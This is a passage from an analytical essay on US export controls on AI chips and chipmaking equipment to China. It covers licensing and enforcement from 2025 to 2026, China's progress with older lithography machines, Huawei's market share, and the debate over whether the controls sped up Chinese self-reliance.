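His most detailed proposal is about industrial policy. He explained the problem with enforcement more clearly than how to fix it, which is unsurprising in two spoken interviews. Someone who accepted his criticism would still have to decide whether to spend additional money on licensing officers, investigators abroad or technology to locate chips.

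### Licensing and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The diffusion rule was never put into practice. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, citing harm to American innovation and to relations with partner countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. BIS issued new compliance guidance at the same time but did not replace the system for tracking chips.

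The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, when Nvidia said it had been assured of licences (Fortune, 2025). In August the government asked for 15% of the revenue. Goodrich's one known comment on these sales dates from that month. According to a summary of an interview by TBPN Digest (2025), he considered the H20 the world's most cost-effective chip for running AI models and thought that exporting it posed a genuine risk to national security. He also complained that news of planned controls leaked months ahead, which gave China time to stockpile. This complaint is closer to the criticism of slow rule-making than anything he said in the Hoover interview. The summary is not a transcript, so the wording may not be his.

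President Trump went further in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to China in return for 25% of the proceeds, as Caixin Global (2025) reported. BIS put the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), and now reviews applications case by case. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and nearly seven times as fast as the H20. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies, in comments to Reuters quoted in TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*.

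Approval did not immediately produce sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that the company had licences and orders for many Chinese customers, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). But Wccftech's *NVIDIA To Claw Back Lost China Market With H200 Approval* quotes a Reuters report that none of the roughly ten approved firms had received a delivery. Beijing had a reason to hold back purchases, since it wants to build up Chinese chipmakers.

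Enforcement became tougher in some respects. In February 2026 the American chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over equipment it had shipped to SMIC through South Korea in 2021 and 2022. Schneider had said this kind of penalty was missing, but it came about four years after the shipments. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that in March US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues, and accused them of diverting servers in a $2.5 billion scheme. The alleged scheme is more than six times the size of the "Luxuriate Your Life" case.

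On 31 May 2026, BIS also had to clarify a rule it had supposedly settled in 2023, confirming that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence for advanced AI chips. Tech Times reported in *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) that Chinese firms might have bought Nvidia's newest chips without licences for 18 months, but administration officials denied that any gap had existed.

The largest change came on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It addresses both kinds of diversion that Goodrich had described on ChinaTalk, the physical movement of chips and the use of data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence for advanced AI chips if they know that a data centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries.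 Centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to sell these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. The rule also tightens the presumptions for chip factories and formally removes the diffusion rule.

The data-centre licence will be difficult to enforce because it does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs such systems and also develops AI models, so someone has to establish which of the two a rented chip is used for. BIS has left much of that work to exporters and data-centre operators, who must investigate their customers.

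Days later, BIS added the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). McGuire said the listing had "ZERO effect" because BIS had left out the key provision (Raw Story, 2026, *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown*). Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, pointed to a possible gap for weaker processors. If they are right, poor drafting weakened an enforcement action, so both explanations for the controls' failures apply to this case. Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under US export law "extremely seriously".

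The number of restricted chips that have reached China is disputed, but recent estimates are high. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that China has received more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That is around a million chips if each draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, identified three likely routes into China, including direct acquisition by Chinese universities and research institutes.

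Nvidia responded to the scrutiny by creating three senior posts for compliance, security and intelligence that report to the chief executive (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). Goodrich is not known to have commented publicly on the H200 licences, the Applied Materials penalty or the events of November 2026, but in January 2025 he said that the industry's own checks were not enough, "despite good efforts".

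## Whether the controls slow China: his judgements of 2024 and the evidence to 2026

Stopping smugglers would achieve little if Chinese factories could make the restricted chips themselves. In his May 2024 article, Goodrich judged that they could not. He wrote that China was "two or three generations" behind Taiwan, South Korea and the United States in leading-edge logic chips because it could not buy the most advanced equipment. It had not replaced the lithography machines it used to import from the Dutch company ASML, and still relied on those already installed. He expected Chinese firms to do well with older chips but fall even further behind in some advanced ones. China would probably remain a "fast-follower", "perennially challenged in keeping pace with global leaders".

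By December he was saying in the Hoover Institution interview that it was "too early" to tell whether the controls were working, because the first big package was only two years old and a new chip takes two or three years to design. The industry had not yet been through a full technology cycle, and Chinese firms had been relying partly on stockpiles. He thought neither supporters nor critics of the controls had an answer yet.

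Four years have passed since October 2022, so it is no longer too early to judge the controls. China's position is fairly easy to check, but it is harder to say how much of it results from the controls.

### Advanced chips from older machines

The best lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. Chinese factories use the previous type, immersion machines, which shine 193-nanometre light through a layer of water. The finest half-pitch a machine can print in one exposure is about a quarter of the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. For an immersion machine, that is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or 36 nanometres. The densest layers of a "7-nanometre" chip (the name of a generation, not a measurement) need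 a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres.

A factory without EUV can print finer lines by patterning the same layer more than once. It prints one set of lines, then a second set in the gaps, which halves the spacing. Repeating this halves it again. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, write in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that a factory without EUV must pattern the dozen or so most critical layers two or four times each. They estimate that Chinese factories spend one and a half to two times as many machine hours on each wafer as TSMC.

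The method also lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. Each exposure has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres, so every added exposure is another chance to ruin the chip. If each exposure of a critical layer spoiled 1% of the chips, 12 exposures would leave 89% of them intact and 48 would leave 62%. The problem gets worse with each generation. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%.

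Goodrich wrote in May 2024 that China was trying to push its lithography machines to make 5-nanometre chips but would struggle to make enough chips for its AI companies. In November 2025, Chris McGuire told Congress that China still could not make anything better than 7-nanometre logic at scale. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) put the lead of the top foreign firms at two generations in 2019 and three by the time he testified. McGuire helped to develop the controls in government, so he has a stake in their success, but *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026), which considers the US strategy a failure, describes much the same limit. It found no clear case by early 2026 of someone opening a Chinese product and finding a 5-nanometre chip that SMIC had made in commercial quantities.

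Goodrich's estimate of the gap has therefore held, at the upper end of his range. But this is weaker evidence about the effect of the October 2022 rules, because the ban on EUV machines predates them by three years and SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022.

His forecast would be in doubt if China built its own EUV machine. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly assembled one with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. Even if a machine works, it still needs much more development before it can print chips reliably all day, and ASML's chief executive has said that China will need 10 to 15 years to match his company's most advanced technology. According to McGuire, a Chinese factory with only domestic equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than the 90-nanometre generation, which dates from 2004.

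### Huawei's output and its share of the market

Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend AI processors in 2025. Most contained stockpiled silicon from TSMC, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, so the figure shows little about what China can make. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies. At two dies per processor, as in the Ascend 910C, that would again make 800,000 processors, but Chinese factories would have to supply the silicon. Fedasiuk and Torres think the factories almost certainly can, although they put China's current output at only 1% to 2% of the capacity of the US-led chip industry.

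Estimates of the factories' maximum output are much higher and less reliable. American Affairs estimates that SMIC has enough ASML machines to make about 70,000 advanced wafers a month and that China's total could approach 100,000 a month by the end of 2026. It then multiplies 100,000 wafers by 30 good dies each to get an upper bound of three million AI chips a year, but 100,000 wafers would be only one month's production at the projected rate. The bound holds only if more than nine tenths of the advanced wafers go to phone processors and other products, and the article concedes that the number of AI chips could be much higher otherwise. The supply of high-bandwidth memory may limit production before the supply of wafers does.

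Huawei itself says it cannot meet demand. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported this in September, and also reported that the training version of Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 960, would arrive three quarters earlier than planned. The chip goes on sale in 2027, and Huawei still trails Nvidia's best products, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

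The size of that gap depends on which chips and dates analysts choose. McGuire calculated in 2025 that China's best AI chip had 20% of the processing power of the best American one, and that the figure would fall to 4% by the end of 2027. David Feith of the Hudson Institute testified in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027, which would put Huawei at about 6%. Both projections rely on the companies' published plans, and Huawei has since changed its plans. Comparisons of single chips also leave out that Huawei links large numbers of weaker processors, which makes up for some of the difference but uses more electricity and equipment.

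Optimistic forecasts for Huawei have been less accurate so far. In May 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, cited analysts who expected the forthcoming Ascend 910C and 910D to match Nvidia's H100 at 60% to 70% of the cost. A year later, Feith said that the newer Ascend 950PR still lagged behind the H100, a chip from 2022.

Huawei's position in the Chinese market is much stronger. The research firm TrendForce projected that domestic companies would supply half of China's AI chips in 2026. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported in June that the two companies were likely to gain further as Nvidia retreated. Huawei's Eric Xu has since claimed that Ascend processors outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though he relied on figures Huawei had collected.

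Chinese firms' share of their home market can rise even if they make no more chips. If Chinese and foreign firms each sell 50 chips, and foreign sales then drop to 10, the Chinese share rises from 50% to 83%. Something like this happened in 2026. Nvidia had still earned nothing from the H200 in China by April, according to the newsletter AI Central. Chinese production is growing too. SMIC plans to double its 7-nanometre capacity during the year, and Huawei aims to make 750,000 of its 950PR processors. "Fast-follower" still describes China's AI chips well, but a follower can take over its home market when the leader isn't selling there.

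### Gaps in the equipment controls

SMIC can expand because its suppliers are still allowed to sell it, or its neighbours, much of what it needs. Chinese buyers took about 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, or roughly 90, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that these machines could process several million 7-nanometre wafers a year. That seems high. A machine running without a break makes about 2.4 million exposures a year, so 90 machines make 216 million. That is enough for 2.7 million wafers if each needs 80 exposures, not counting repeat exposures of the same layer. Factories can use simpler machines for the less critical layers, but they also use many immersion machines for ordinary chips.

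McGuire identified three gaps between the American and allied rules:

- Japan and the Netherlands still allow sales of some immersion machines to China, and they restrict only certain advanced tools for advanced factories, where the United States restricts everything.
- Their engineers may service equipment at those factories, including ones that belong to SMIC and Huawei. The machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and McGuire doubts that China could keep them running without ASML.
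- Their companies may sell components to most Chinese toolmakers, which American companies may not.

The December 2024 rules could have closed some of these gaps, but BIS exempted both countries. McGuire wants to suspend the exemptions until the allies adopt equivalent rules, and to require a licence for every machine that can handle the 300-millimetre wafers used for advanced chips. Older factories use these wafers too, so this would also slow China's production of ordinary chips. Fedasiuk and Torres propose a narrower test based on what a machine can do, such as how precisely it aligns a chip's layers. ASML would lose a great deal of business under either proposal, and China would probably retaliate.

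Goodrich's November 2022 warning about acting without allies was based on forecasts of harm, and a congressional investigation has since found some harm. From 2022 to 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American firms could not sell to, while their total revenue from China grew by half. Part of that increase was no loss to American companies, because none of them makes lithography machines that rival ASML's. But Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research.

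### Whether the controls sped up self-reliance

The most common objection to the controls is that they push China to replace American technology sooner. When the Hoover interviewer, Elizabeth Economy, suggested this, Goodrich answered that China had already been investing in equipment, materials, software, AI chips and memory, "every single one" of the areas under discussion. He said the investment had certainly grown in intensity and scope since, but found it hard to say whether the controls or the general breakdown in relations had caused this. He accepted part of the objection, saying that even narrow controls are a signal to China to "double down".

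In *China's Evolving Fortress Economy*, a paper for IGCC published in July 2024, Goodrich (2024) traced Xi Jinping's warnings about dangerous times back to 2014. In April 2020, as the pandemic disrupted trade, Xi called for a domestic supply system that could keep the economy running in "extreme situations", with at least one substitute source for every important product. The five-year plan of March 2021 made this policy, and in 2024 the government set aside more than one trillion yuan for strategic and security projects. The paper is mostly about food, energy and reserves, and discusses chips only briefly. It shows that self-reliance is a much wider programme than a response to chip controls. But the main policies date from 2020 onwards, after Washington had already acted against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, so the paper cannot establish what China would have done without any controls.

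The history of chip policy is better evidence on that point. In *Gray Rhinos and Black Swans* (2024), an IGCC podcast episode, Goodrich pointed to a 2006 domestic innovation programme, the 2014 chip investment fund and the 2015 Made in China 2025 plan. He thought the urgency was what had changed. Gregory Allen makes the same case in more detail in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap already called for domestic firms to supply 30% of the equipment for 14- to 20-nanometre chips by 2025, and for a Chinese EUV machine by 2030. Allen adds that China came to dominate solar cells without any American controls on solar manufacturing equipment.

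The opposing case is mainly that the controls pushed Chinese chipmakers to buy domestic machines. Government money had been available for years, but chipmakers preferred foreign machines because they worked better. American Affairs argues that without the controls they would have gone on avoiding domestic ones. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a paper by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of the think tank CSIS, puts Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 10% to 15% before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025.

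Goodrich's answer does not really address this argument, because he was talking about investment, not about what factories choose to buy. Allen's data does not address it either, because it ends before most of the jump. Allen also describes a case that supports the critics. In 2019 YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working to remove American technology because they feared future controls, although no significant controls yet applied to the company. Allen agrees that the controls increased China's desire to replace foreign equipment, but argues that they reduced its ability to do so by cutting off American parts and expertise.

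So the controls probably did speed up the switch to Chinese equipment, and Goodrich doubted their role more than the later evidence warrants. How much the controls contributed is unclear, because Beijing was also ordering companies to buy domestic products. Shivakumar and colleagues say the gains probably came from equipment for older generations of chips, where Goodrich had expected China to become more self-sufficient.

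### The cost to American companies

Critics also argue that lost sales in China leave American firms with less to spend on research. Shivakumar and Wessner did so in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, where they called the controls "at best a short-term palliative" and asked for more public support for the industry.

The largest estimate comes from *Decoupling Risks*, an ITIF report (Long 2025) that models complete separation from the Chinese market, which no administration has imposed. In that scenario, American chip companies would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year, equal to everything they sold in China in 2024, and cut research spending by 24%, or $14 billion. In the mildest scenario, where the government blocks sales only to listed companies, Long assumes a 10% loss, which comes to $7.7 billion in sales and about $1.4 billion in research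 spending. Because Long assumes the share of sales lost, the model cannot show what the actual controls cost. It also leaves out the foreign direct product rule, which stops some foreign rivals from taking over the lost business.

For chipmaking equipment, actual sales figures are available, and they suggest the opposite. Allen found that the three largest American toolmakers increased their revenue in China faster than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. He attributes this mostly to stockpiling, which means some of those sales replaced later ones. Companies have also told CSIS that they would have grown considerably faster if Chinese customers had not been designing out American equipment.

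Allen found clearer harm in the shift of some manufacturing abroad. In 2021 the American toolmakers' sales to China were 1.6 times the value of the equipment exported there from the United States, and by 2024 the ratio had risen to 3.1. The companies kept their business in China but increasingly supplied it from factories in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, at first largely because some controls applied only to goods leaving the United States.

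### When to use the leverage

Goodrich also asked in the Hoover interview, "Do you use all that leverage now, later, when?", but did not answer the question. The United States has leverage only while China needs its technology. Strict controls do the most damage early, when China has few substitutes, but they also give China the strongest reason to develop substitutes. Waiting keeps Chinese customers dependent for longer but lets them buy more machines.

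Events since 2019 mostly count against waiting. YMTC began replacing American suppliers before it faced serious restrictions, so holding back did not keep it dependent on them. The Netherlands did not extend its controls to more immersion machines until September 2024, and Chinese chipmakers stocked up in the meantime. Allen concluded that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits.

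China's own leverage complicates the choice. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that Beijing's restrictions on rare earth exports frightened the Trump administration into a truce over technology, perhaps weakening America's long-term advantage. Goodrich's fortress economy paper contains an early sign of this strategy, the April 2020 speech in which Xi said that China should make the world more dependent on its supply chains to deter foreigners from cutting it off.

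In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), Rhodium Group described a choice between using the controls to bargain with China and enforcing them robustly, but thought a middle path more likely. If Allen is right about half measures, that path would give Chinese companies a reason to replace American technology and let them keep buying it while they do.
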